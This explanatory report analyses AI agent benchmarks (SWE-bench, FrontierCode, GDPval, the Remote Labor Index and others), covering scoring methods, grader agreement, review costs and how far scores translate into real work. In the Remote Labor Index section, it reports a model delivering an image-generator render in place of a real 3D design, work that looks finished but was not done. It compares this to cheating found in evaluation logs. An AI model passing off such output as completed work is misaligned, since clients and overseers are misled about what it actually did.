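METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) addresses several of these weaknesses. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, the documentation generator Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether to accept each patch or request changes, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

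Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches. The projects had merged all of these at the time, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR divided the AI acceptance rates by this baseline, so a model whose patches were acceptable on 34% of tasks would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored 24.2 percentage points lower on average with the maintainers than with the automated tests. The maintainers would have merged only about half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

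The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain. With only 47 human patches, the true baseline could easily be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The lower the baseline, the better the models look. But the gap appeared in all three projects, and it stayed about the same when METR counted any patch that the maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

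The maintainers rejected some patches for style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which a second attempt could probably fix. They rejected others for breaking other code or failing to solve the problem, even though these patches had passed the tests. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Anthropic models did. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

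The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer usually revises a pull request after comments, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The study was lenient in other ways, since METR deleted leftover debugging files from the patches and told the maintainers not to object to missing tests.

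OpenAI's audits found tests that reject good patches, while METR found tests that accept bad ones, so the results seem at first to conflict. METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. They would have accepted a failed patch for only one task.

Both findings can be true. OpenAI looked at tasks that o3 often failed, where unfair tests should be most common, and asked whether the tests could reject a valid solution. METR asked whether maintainers wanted the patches that had failed, and a patch that fails an unfair test can still be bad. Still, 27 tasks from three projects are too few to show that unfair tests rarely matter.

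### FrontierCode and mergeable code

Having maintainers review every patch would be too slow for a benchmark that people run on each new model. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to build the maintainers' judgement into an automated grader. They work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin.

More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote 150 tasks based on their own repositories, spending over 40 hours on each. The agent gets a short description of the task and the project's general guidelines. The grader then runs several kinds of check:

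- It runs hidden tests. For some complex tasks, a language model first adapts these to the names the agent chose, which is meant to prevent failures like the one in pylint.
- It runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail. A test that passes on code with the bug still in it doesn't detect the bug.
- It checks whether the agent changed more files or lines than the task needed.
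- A language model reviews the patch for readability and for whether it follows the project's conventions.

The maintainers marked some requirements as blockers, meaning they would refuse to merge a patch that failed any of them. A patch that fails a blocker scores zero. Any other patch gets a weighted score for everything it did well. Each model attempts every task five times, and its result is the average over all attempts.

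At launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest scores: 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 (called Main) and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition later released version 1.1, which gives zero to runs it flags for unfair internet use, such as looking up the solution. OpenAI published these version 1.1 scores in September 2026.

| Model | Main (100 tasks) | Extended (150 tasks) |
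|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.5% | 64.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.4% | 63.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 64.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50.9% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.5% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 43.6% | 56.3% |

In October, LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* page listed Claude Opus 5.5 first, at 54.6%. Cognition has since moved its public leaderboard to version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page.

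The top three models in OpenAI's table are within 0.2 points of each other on Main, so their order means very little. The comparison also wasn't quite equal, because OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions, including "The goal is clean, mergeable code", and mentions none for the other models. OpenAI took these instructions from a similar message in its own coding product and says it didn't tune them for the benchmark. If they helped, that would support METR's view that better prompting fixes some of these problems.

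FrontierCode's grader is clearly closer to a maintainer's review than SWE-bench's tests are, but it isn't obvious that it gets the difficult cases right. In one task, the agent has to create a helper function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output is identical, but this counts as a blocker because a later change to the helper would affect only the first line of these warnings.

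That seems reasonable to correct in a review, but it is much less clear that it should score zero, the same as a patch that doesn't work, because METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. Lu and colleagues' announcement doesn't include a score for human programmers on the tasks, so it is hard to say how far 54.6% is below what a good programmer would get.

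The announcement is also inconsistent about the grader's accuracy. It claims a rate of false positives (bad solutions that pass) 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's, but elsewhere applies the 81% figure to all errors and to other leading benchmarks as well. Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, which makes these claims hard for others to check.

### Repeat success and unsupervised work

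If the tests are sound, a pass supports the claim that this model, in this scaffold, wrote a patch that fixed the problem in the cases the tests cover. That is still much more than an exam score can support. A large difference in pass rates on the same tasks probably reflects a real difference in programming ability.

A pass is much weaker evidence of what would happen on the next attempt. When OpenAI ran o3 on SWE-bench Verified 64 times, more than a quarter of the tasks were not solved consistently. A single run wouldn't have shown which of those tasks the model could sometimes solve. FrontierCode's five attempts are better than one, but its headline score averages them, so a consistent model and an erratic one could still get the same score, like the two refund agents that both succeeded 90% of the time.

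Open-source projects can tolerate this because a maintainer reads each patch before it goes in. METR's maintainers would have caught the patches that broke other code, but reviewing them would have taken time. METR suggests this hidden work makes it slightly less surprising that experienced programmers were slower with AI tools in one of its earlier studies. If a company lets an agent merge its own patches, the tests may be the only check left, and some of the patches that METR's maintainers rejected for not working had passed the tests. Untidy code would also get through, though it might do no harm for months, until somebody has to change it.

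These benchmarks also don't test whether an agent knows when to stop and ask. The scikit-learn user asked if they were missing something, and the right response depended on what the maintainers intended for the `copy` option. A new programmer on the project could have asked the maintainers, but an agent on SWE-bench has to guess to have any chance of passing, and one that recognised the ambiguity and stopped would score zero.

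## How does GDPval compare AI work with that of experienced professionals?

Hidden tests can't check whether a sales forecast or a nursing care plan is good. So for GDPval, a benchmark named after gross domestic product, OpenAI had professionals compare AI work with a human professional's without telling them which was which. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built the benchmark and how seven models performed.

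### Choosing the occupations

GDPval covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, such as manufacturing, health care, finance and government. In each sector, the researchers chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages, up to a maximum of five. They used GPT-4o to classify every task in the US Department of Labor's description of an occupation, and counted the occupation as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, giving more weight to important and frequent tasks. The 44 selected occupations include lawyers, registered nurses, software developers, concierges and private detectives. Workers in these occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

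Professionals in these occupations then wrote the tasks from their own work. They had at least four years of experience, and 14 on average, and fewer than one in ten applicants was accepted. Each occupation has 30 tasks, 1,320 in total, and each task went through about five rounds of human review. OpenAI published five tasks per occupation, or 220 in total, and the paper's scores are based on these.

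*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) disputes GDP as the starting point. It argues that AI revenue will come mainly from a few fields, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and presents a rival benchmark built around them. The best model scores only 12% on it, so scores depend heavily on which work a benchmark covers.

### From a golf club's brief to a PDF

A *GDPval* conference poster by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues reproduces a task for a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club has a secondary membership, called the hale club, that lets new or prospective members stay on the property while they buy or build a home there. The concierge team handles reservations for these stays and needs an official guide to entering them.

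The agent gets a brief and two Word files, one listing the steps for making a reservation and the other containing screenshots of the software. It has to use these to make a PDF that covers every step and system, with screenshots in the right places. The PDF should look professionally branded and work both on screen and in print. The agent delivers it once, without asking questions or getting comments on a draft.

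The professional who wrote the task also produced a PDF. A grader from the same occupation gets the brief, the two files, and the professional's PDF and the AI's, without labels showing which is which. The grader ranks the PDFs and writes a justification. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average.

A golf club might well pay for this guide, so the task is much closer to a job than an exam question is. But someone had already worked out how the reservation system operates and written down the steps. If those steps were out of date, a concierge who used the system every day would probably notice, but the agent could copy the mistake and still win the comparison with a clearer layout.

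### What a win or a tie means

The grader rates the AI's deliverable as better than the professional's, as good, or worse. The *win-or-tie rate* is the share of comparisons in which the grader rates the AI's deliverable better or as good. In the original study, each model attempted every public task three times and three graders judged each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model.

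A model can match professionals on this measure without scoring 100%. If two equally skilled professionals did all the tasks, each would win equally often, so with no ties either would score 50% against the other. If 20% of comparisons were ties, each would win 40% and tie 20%, for a score of 60%. A model that scores well above 60% is therefore probably producing work that graders like more than a typical professional's.

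Graders' preferences depend partly on how the work looks. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in their study, did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was better at calculations and following instructions. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, such as the stray black squares in more than half of its PDFs. When the researchers prompted GPT-5 to turn its files into images and inspect them before delivering, the black squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points, although the prompt added no knowledge of law or accounting.

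Clients care about formatting too, so it isn't wrong for graders to reward it, but a paying customer would presumably care more about a wrong total than an ugly table. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, that little is known about how the comparisons are run, including what encourages graders to think like a paying customer rather than judge on surface features.

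The comparisons also weren't perfectly blind. The researchers removed model names from the files but didn't change the writing. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes called itself Grok. A grader who recognised the AI's work could have scored it higher or lower as a result.

### How often graders agree

To measure agreement between graders, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if the AI's work was better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it was worse. Agreement between two graders is one minus the difference between their scores, averaged over many deliverables. Agreement between human experts was 71%. Two graders who chose better or worse by tossing coins would get 50%, so 71% is closer to chance than to full agreement.

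Random disagreements between experts largely cancel out over 1,980 comparisons, so they affect a model's overall score less than they affect the judgment of a single deliverable. If one expert prefers the AI's version of a contract, there is a considerable chance that the next expert won't.

OpenAI also trained an automated grader to predict what experts would prefer. It agreed with them 66% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%, so the grader was 16 points better than chance and the experts were 21 points better. The grader, which is built on GPT-5, agreed less with experts when it judged OpenAI's stronger models. OpenAI links this to evidence that models favour their own answers. It also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't handle them reliably, in some cases because it has no internet access. OpenAI still recommends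 using human experts.

GDPval-AA, a separate benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs on OpenAI's public tasks, leaves human work out of the comparison. Every model uses the same scaffold. According to Brand and Burnham, Google's Gemini 3 Pro picks the better of two AI models' deliverables. The results become Elo ratings, which come from chess and use the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often each will win.

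In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on version 2 of GDPval-AA. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the judge would prefer the older model's work about 56% of the time. No professional took part, so the ratings don't show whether either model's work is as good as a professional's and can't be converted into GDPval's win-or-tie rate.

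### Scores since September 2025

The best published win-or-tie rate rose from just under half to 84.9% in seven months. The first score below comes from the original study, the next two from Brand and Burnham's analysis, and the other six from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

| Reported | Model | Win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 (highest reasoning setting) | 71% |
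| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

An improvement of 37 points is far too large to be luck, but small differences could be. If each of the 220 tasks produced one verdict, a score of 85% would have a margin of error of about five points either way. More graders per task would narrow that margin, but Brand and Burnham note that nobody has stated how many graders took part in the later evaluations. GPT-5.5 Pro costs much more than GPT-5.5 and scored 2.6 points lower, a difference that may well be noise.

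Adding wins and ties together also hides how often graders preferred the AI's work. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, while GPT-5.2 won 50% and tied 21%. The two models are three points apart in the table but ten points apart in wins. OpenAI's April results don't separate wins from ties, so it isn't clear how much of the 84.9% is wins.

OpenAI's September launch table for GPT-6 Astra doesn't list GDPval. In November 2026 the company reported results on GDPval v2, an internal follow-up with longer assignments from consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 5.3 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol. GDPval v2 uses different tasks, so these gains don't extend the series in the table.

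### Why 85% of comparisons isn't 85% of a job

An occupation can qualify for GDPval even if 40% of its tasks are done away from a computer. If an agent could handle 85% of the digital tasks in such an occupation, that would be only 51% of all its tasks. The true share would probably be lower because GDPval also leaves out digital work that involves proprietary software, personal data, communication with other people or a lot of unwritten knowledge. For example, the benchmark includes the golf club's guide but not dealing with a member who turns up on the wrong day.

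The rate also gives every task equal weight, however long it takes. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and steadily worse as tasks got longer. Suppose an agent succeeds on 17 two-hour tasks and fails on three twenty-hour tasks. Its success rate is 85%, but the tasks it succeeded on account for only 34 of the 94 hours of work, or 36%.

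The average can also be misleading for a particular employer. At launch, the strongest models nearly matched professionals in government, retail and wholesale work, while every model did poorly in some other sectors. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* observes that models seemed to struggle more in occupations that depend on building relationships or working out what a client really wants. A law firm would learn more from the results for lawyers than from the average, though those results are very uncertain because there are only five public tasks per occupation.

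The 84.9% figure also doesn't show whether an agent always fails on the same tasks, like refund agent A, or fails at random, like agent B. The original study had three attempts at each task, so its data could help separate these cases, but the headline rate averages the attempts.

### What happens in the other 15%

A loss on GDPval means only that the grader preferred the professional's work. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review a sample of GPT-5's losses to find out how bad the work was.

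| Rating | Meaning | Share of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable but subpar | Usable, but the professional's was stronger | about 48% |
| Model better | The second expert disagreed with the first | about 23% |
| Bad | Not fit for use, but not dangerous | about 26% |
| Catastrophic | Harmful or dangerously wrong | about 3% |

GDPval's examples of catastrophic work include a wrong diagnosis, a recommendation to commit fraud and an insult to a customer. About 29% of the losses were unusable.

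If GPT-5.5's losses followed the same pattern, 1,000 tasks would produce about 151 losses. Roughly 39 would be unusable, and another four or five would be harmful. This estimate is rough because the experts rated GPT-5, not GPT-5.5. A better model's mistakes could be milder, or just as serious and harder to spot. The experts also rated only losses. A report can beat the professional's and still contain a dangerous error, particularly if the grader misses it or the professional made a worse one.

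Four or five harmful deliverables in 1,000 would be too many for high-stakes, unsupervised work. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan proposed a threshold for such work, and its lower end, 99.9%, allows one failure of any kind in 1,000. Four or five harmful deliverables in 1,000 might be acceptable if they were drafts that a professional reads carefully, but reading them takes time.

### What checking the work costs

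OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), which announced GDPval, claims that the best models can complete the benchmark's tasks roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts. OpenAI adds that these figures include only the model's running time and fees, not the human oversight and repeated attempts that real work requires.

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the saving with some of that work included. In their simplest version, a professional gives the task to the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

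$$T = M + R + (1-w)H$$

where $M$ is the model's time, $R$ is the review time, $w$ is the model's win rate and $H$ is the professional's time for the task. For the public tasks, $H$ was 404 minutes on average and $R$ was 109 minutes. GPT-5's win rate was 39%, and it was 90 times faster than the professional, so $M$ was about 4.5 minutes.

The total is about $4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 = 360$ minutes. The professional saves 44 of 404 minutes, so the work is 1.12 times faster instead of 90 times. The cost falls from $361 to about $307, which is 1.18 times cheaper, compared with 474 times if only the fees are counted. With GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of the time, the professional would have been faster working alone.

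A higher score saves time, but the need for review limits the saving. With the same model and review times, a success rate of 84.9% would cut the total to about 175 minutes, making the work 2.3 times faster. Even a model that always succeeded would make the work only 3.6 times faster, because the professional would still spend 109 minutes checking it. Any further saving would have to come from reviewing faster or skipping review.

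The researchers also considered a professional who keeps asking the model for new attempts until one is good enough. They estimated that GPT-5 would make the work 1.39 times faster this way. But this figure assumes that every task has the average success rate of 39%, which gives about 2.6 attempts per task. The actual saving depends on how the failures are spread across tasks, which an average win rate doesn't show. If GPT-5 succeeded 68% of the time on half the tasks and 10% on the other half, the average would still be 39%, but a task would take 5.7 attempts and about 650 minutes on average, much longer than the professional would need alone. A sensible professional who could tell which tasks were hard would give up on those sooner.

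Some of the assumptions understate the model's usefulness. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a professional would usually improve the prompt after a bad attempt and get quicker at reviewing. The estimate also leaves out the review that companies give to people's work. Since nearly three quarters of GPT-5's losing outputs were usable, a professional could often use or repair the draft instead of starting again. But the estimate favors the model by leaving out the cost of catastrophic mistakes that reviewers miss.

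Failures matter most if nobody reviews the work. If GPT-5.5's losses to professionals were as severe as GPT-5's, using it for 220 tasks without review would save about $79,000 of professional time but produce around one catastrophic deliverable and nine other unusable ones. A company producing internal guides might accept this, but a clinic writing care plans almost certainly shouldn't.

### Complete briefs and hindsight

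OpenAI acknowledges that GDPval, with 30 tasks in each of 44 occupations, covers only a limited first selection of knowledge work. Every task comes with precise instructions and allows only one submission, so an agent never has to revise a legal brief after a client's comments. OpenAI also notes in the announcement that a lawyer may need to talk to the client before deciding whether a legal brief is the right approach.

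The graders thought 89% of the briefs were about as clear and detailed as they would expect in real life. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's caveat, because professionals often get clear briefs only after someone has spent time working out what is needed, and the test leaves out that earlier work. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the briefs to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse.

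Brand and Burnham found that more than half of the tasks involve research and depend on the live web, which changes over time. Two of the public tasks pointed to sources that no longer worked. About 5% of the tasks assume a date that has since passed. One calls for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, written as if those months were still ahead. A model tested later can look up what happened, but the professional's version is not updated.

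Brand and Burnham think it's plausible that hindsight makes these tasks easier, but they haven't shown that it does. If hindsight turned all of them from losses into wins, it would add about five points to a model's score. That could matter when comparing a new model with one tested months earlier, but it can't explain most of the rise from 47.6% to 84.9%.

Brand and Burnham expect scores on GDPval and two similar benchmarks to track how useful AI is as an assistant for separate tasks, rather than how well it could replace a whole job. A more recent result from Epoch AI fits that view. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried GPT-6.2 Astra and five other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. OpenAI, however, advertises "Professional outputs that match industry standards" in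 *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

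## How well do agents complete whole freelance and professional projects?

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It tests agents on entire freelance projects that people have already completed. In one project, the agent gets photographs of a pair of earbuds and must deliver a 3D model and five animations of the product's features. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on it. The benchmark's main score, the *automation rate*, is the share of projects where human evaluators judge the AI's deliverable at least as good as the professional's.

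### How a finished job becomes a test

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* mostly from old work they bought from freelancers. They posted a job on Upwork for each of 43 kinds of work and recruited 358 freelancers, who supplied 550 projects at an average price of $41. After checking and cleaning, they kept 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. A few dozen came from outside Upwork, mostly digital work that they found online and used with its makers' permission.

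The professionals spent an average of 28.9 hours on each project, with a median of 11.5 hours. The average price was $633 and the median was $200, and the 240 projects were worth $143,991 in total. They include video, architecture, product design, music and data analysis. The researchers excluded tutoring because it needs a client, project management because it needs a team, and search-engine optimisation because the results take too long. They also excluded back-end programming because it is hard to inspect in a web viewer.

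The agent gets the brief and the client's files. Three evaluators then compare its deliverable with the professional's. They decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would reject the agent's work, accept it as meeting the brief equally well, or accept it and consider it better overall.

Evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each comparison, while GDPval's graders spent more than an hour on much shorter pieces of work. In 2025, a few minutes was usually enough to find a serious flaw. Across roughly 400 evaluations, 45.6% of deliverables were poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupt or unusable files. Some agents delivered 8 seconds of video when the brief asked for 8 minutes.

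The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly everything fails. Two people who each accepted 3% of deliverables at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers also audited every deliverable marked as a success, which is a better safeguard. They expect agreement to fall as the AI's work gets more complex.

### From six projects to 99

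In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores for three newer models. The latest scores below come from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article that reproduces the leaderboard's top five as of 10 November.

| Reported | Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
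| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 17.1% | 41 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
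| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last column is calculated from the rates. The rates correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240, although Mazeika and colleagues planned to score only 230 projects and publish the other ten as examples.

Some reports give Fable 5's score as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that this figure covered only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the researchers could evaluate the rest.

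Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard gives no confidence intervals. With 240 projects, a score near 20% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the one-project difference between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is too small to be meaningful. Fable 5.2's lead of 48 projects is much too large to be due to chance.

According to Welingelichte Kringen, CAIS says the top score doubles every three months. That fits the past year, but it can't continue for long, because a score of 41.3% can double only once without exceeding 100%.

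The automation rate also gives cheap and expensive projects equal weight. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in 2025, but its six successes were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value.

### Better models or a better set-up?

Both the models and the test conditions changed between October and July. Agents in the first evaluations had a budget of $30 per project. According to Brand and Burnham, these agents also had one hour in total, and much of the relevant software wasn't installed. The scaffold mattered too, as GPT-5 completed four projects when it worked through a command line and two when it had to operate a screen.

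By July, agents had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when needed, and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. CAIS ran each model in its developer's coding scaffold, Claude Code or Codex, with an added tool for clicking and typing. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run.

CAIS also added a second agent as a critic, because agents tend to overrate their own work. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the result with the brief, as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises the work until the critic approves it or the money runs out. CAIS found that this improved results, but its update doesn't include a score without the critic.

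The update also doesn't include a run of an old model in the new set-up, which would be the cleanest way to separate these effects. But the existing scores allow a rough guess. CAIS and Scale AI had already extended the time limit and installed more software when they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still completed only nine projects, so those two changes alone probably didn't raise scores much. Opus 4.8 later completed twice as many projects as Opus 4.6, and the new scaffold and critic could explain much of that gain. Fable 5 then did nearly twice as well as Opus 4.8, but both ran in Claude Code with a critic, so the scaffold and critic can't explain the difference. Fable 5 had a larger budget, but CAIS set both budgets high enough that most runs finished without reaching them.

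Better models probably account for most of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%, though the better set-up may account for several points. The jump to 41.3% is harder to divide between the two. Welingelichte Kringen mentions a budget for each project but not its size, so Fable 5.2 may have had a larger budget than the models below it.

Including a critic is fair because a business can use one too, but a customer who gives the same model an hour and no critic should expect worse work.

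The set-up also affects the cost. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 limit on every project, the 240 attempts would have cost $36,000, or about $950 for each of the 38 acceptable results, compared with the $633 a professional charged on average. The real cost was lower because most runs stopped before the limit, but it doesn't include the time needed to identify the acceptable results.

### A bathroom render without a usable model

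One architecture project shows why finding them is difficult. The client supplied a scanned floor plan, site photos and measurements, and wanted an accurate floor plan with dimensions, furniture layout options, and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. A designer would normally build a 3D model of the room and render the images from it, so that they match the room's measurements.

GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive render and a 3D model, but the 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. GPT-5.5 had made the render separately with an image generator. A client who approved the design from the render could order tiles and a bath without having a usable design for the room.

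This resembles the cheating that Hamin and Edelman found in evaluation logs, because the result looks right but the work behind it wasn't done. An evaluator who looked only at the picture could easily have accepted it. The critic agent apparently didn't stop it, unless the budget ran out first.

Fable 5 produced a better floor plan and a more detailed 3D model. But CAIS says a client wouldn't accept any of the three Fable 5 deliverables it chose as examples. One was a redesigned engagement ring that at first looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but the evaluators then noticed that the prongs holding the stone were crudely shaped.

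### Why the automated judge accepted too much

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so CAIS built an agent to act as the judge. The agent opens both deliverables in real applications, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. CAIS tuned it on four earlier models, adjusting a single threshold until its overall acceptance rate matched the human evaluators' rate of 3.3%. CAIS then tried the judge on two newer models.

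| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | ~3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge accepted GPT-5.5's deliverables on about 43 projects, while people accepted them on 15. At least 28 of the judge's acceptances, about two thirds, were therefore mistakes.

The good match on the four earlier models did not predict this. Those models had only 32 successes between them, so the threshold was based on very few examples of acceptable work. The newer models may also have produced more work that looks finished at a glance, which would test the judge in a new way.

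According to CAIS, this is because judging a project takes many of the same skills as doing it. To catch the problem with the bathroom render, the judge has to open the 3D file in the right program, move around the model and notice that it doesn't match the picture. Today's agents are weak at using this kind of software, so an agent that can't build the model properly may not be able to inspect it either.

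The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. It could therefore help a developer see whether a new version has improved, but it would be much less useful to a company deciding whether to send a particular deliverable to a client.

### Office work among irrelevant files

APEX-Agents, from the recruitment and data company Mercor, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Professionals in these fields wrote its 480 tasks, which take an expert about two hours each on average. In one task, the agent has to decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under EU law. The file system it works in contains details of the breach and articles on the relevant law, but also another client's files and privacy laws from outside the EU.

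For about 90% of the tasks, the agent answers in text instead of producing a file, and a language model checks the answer against a list of specific facts. Brand and Burnham consider this reasonable because the facts are fairly objective. Checking them is also easier than judging a 3D bathroom design.

*APEX-Agents* (2026) reports a top score of 24.0% at launch, achieved by Google's Gemini 3 Flash with one attempt at each task. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 30%. Both models are much older than those at the top of the Remote Labor Index.

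The task writers used language models to make the tasks harder, so agents might do better on a junior banker's everyday work. A score of 30% therefore doesn't mean that agents can do 30% of that work.

### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam is meant to grade professional projects without human evaluators. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), led by a team at the University of California, Berkeley, worked with more than 250 experts to collect 1,490 tasks across 55 fields. The experts submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks, and engineers turned them into tasks an agent can attempt on a Linux or Windows machine. The researchers released 150 tasks and kept the rest private.

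Wherever possible, they accepted only projects whose results a program could check. "Design an RPG game with monsters" was too open-ended, but reproducing an existing game was acceptable because a script can make the same moves in both versions and compare the results.

Most graders have two stages. If the agent's task is to plan the path of a cutting machine, for example, the grader might first check whether the tool collides with anything, and give a score of zero if it does. Otherwise, the grader measures how closely the finished surface matches the expert's. A few tasks, such as those involving video, need a language model to answer narrow yes-or-no questions about the result.

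Grading with a script is cheap and repeatable, but it changes which work gets tested. Clients often pay for things with no single right answer, such as a logo or an advertisement, and a script is least able to judge those projects.

The public tasks fall into three overlapping tiers. *Near-Term* has 67 tasks that current agents can partly complete, *Full-Spectrum* has 55 that together cover every field, and *Last-Exam* has the 38 hardest. The best system in the paper, GPT-5.5 in Codex, got full marks on 38.1% of Near-Term tasks, 22.7% of Full-Spectrum tasks and none of the Last-Exam tasks, for 24.0% overall. No system in the paper passed more than one Last-Exam task.

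### Do 24% and 59% measure the same thing?

In September, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra's score on Agents' Last Exam as 59.3%. That score and GPT-5.5's 24.0% almost certainly measure different things, so the large gap between them may not reflect real progress over those few months.

The benchmark has two scores. The *full-pass rate* is the share of tasks on which the agent gets full marks. The *mean score* also gives credit for partly correct work, so it is always at least as high. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* lists both for the same runs, and LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam* gives both for a later model from the Chinese developer MiniMax. OpenAI's table doesn't show which score it uses.

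| Model | Full-pass rate | Mean score | OpenAI's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24.0% | 42.8% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 22.0% | 40.5% | 48.7% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 29.6% | 55.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 53.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 55.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 59.3% |

Fable 5 appears in both sets of results, which allows a comparison. OpenAI's figure for it is more than twice its full-pass rate in the other set but only eight points above its mean score there, so OpenAI is probably reporting a mean score. The eight-point gap could come from a different scaffold or set of tasks, or from OpenAI reporting each model's best result at any reasoning setting.

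If that is right, GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.5 by around 16 points, from 42.8% to 59.3%, though some of that may come from the different conditions. For the three models with both scores, the full-pass rate is a little over half the mean score. The same ratio would put Astra's full-pass rate at about 32%. This is only an estimate, but it is a better guide to how many tasks Astra finished than its mean score of 59.3%.

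Clauday's *Agents' Last Exam* reports an overall pass rate of 26.2% for GPT-5.5. The 24.0% figure is also an overall pass rate, so the small difference probably reflects an earlier version of the results.

Newer scores are also hard to compare. LLM Reference lists 39.5% for Gemini 4 Argon in October and 75.8% for a Google model in November. The October score counts only full passes, while the November score includes partial credit and is based on a revised set of 122 tasks.

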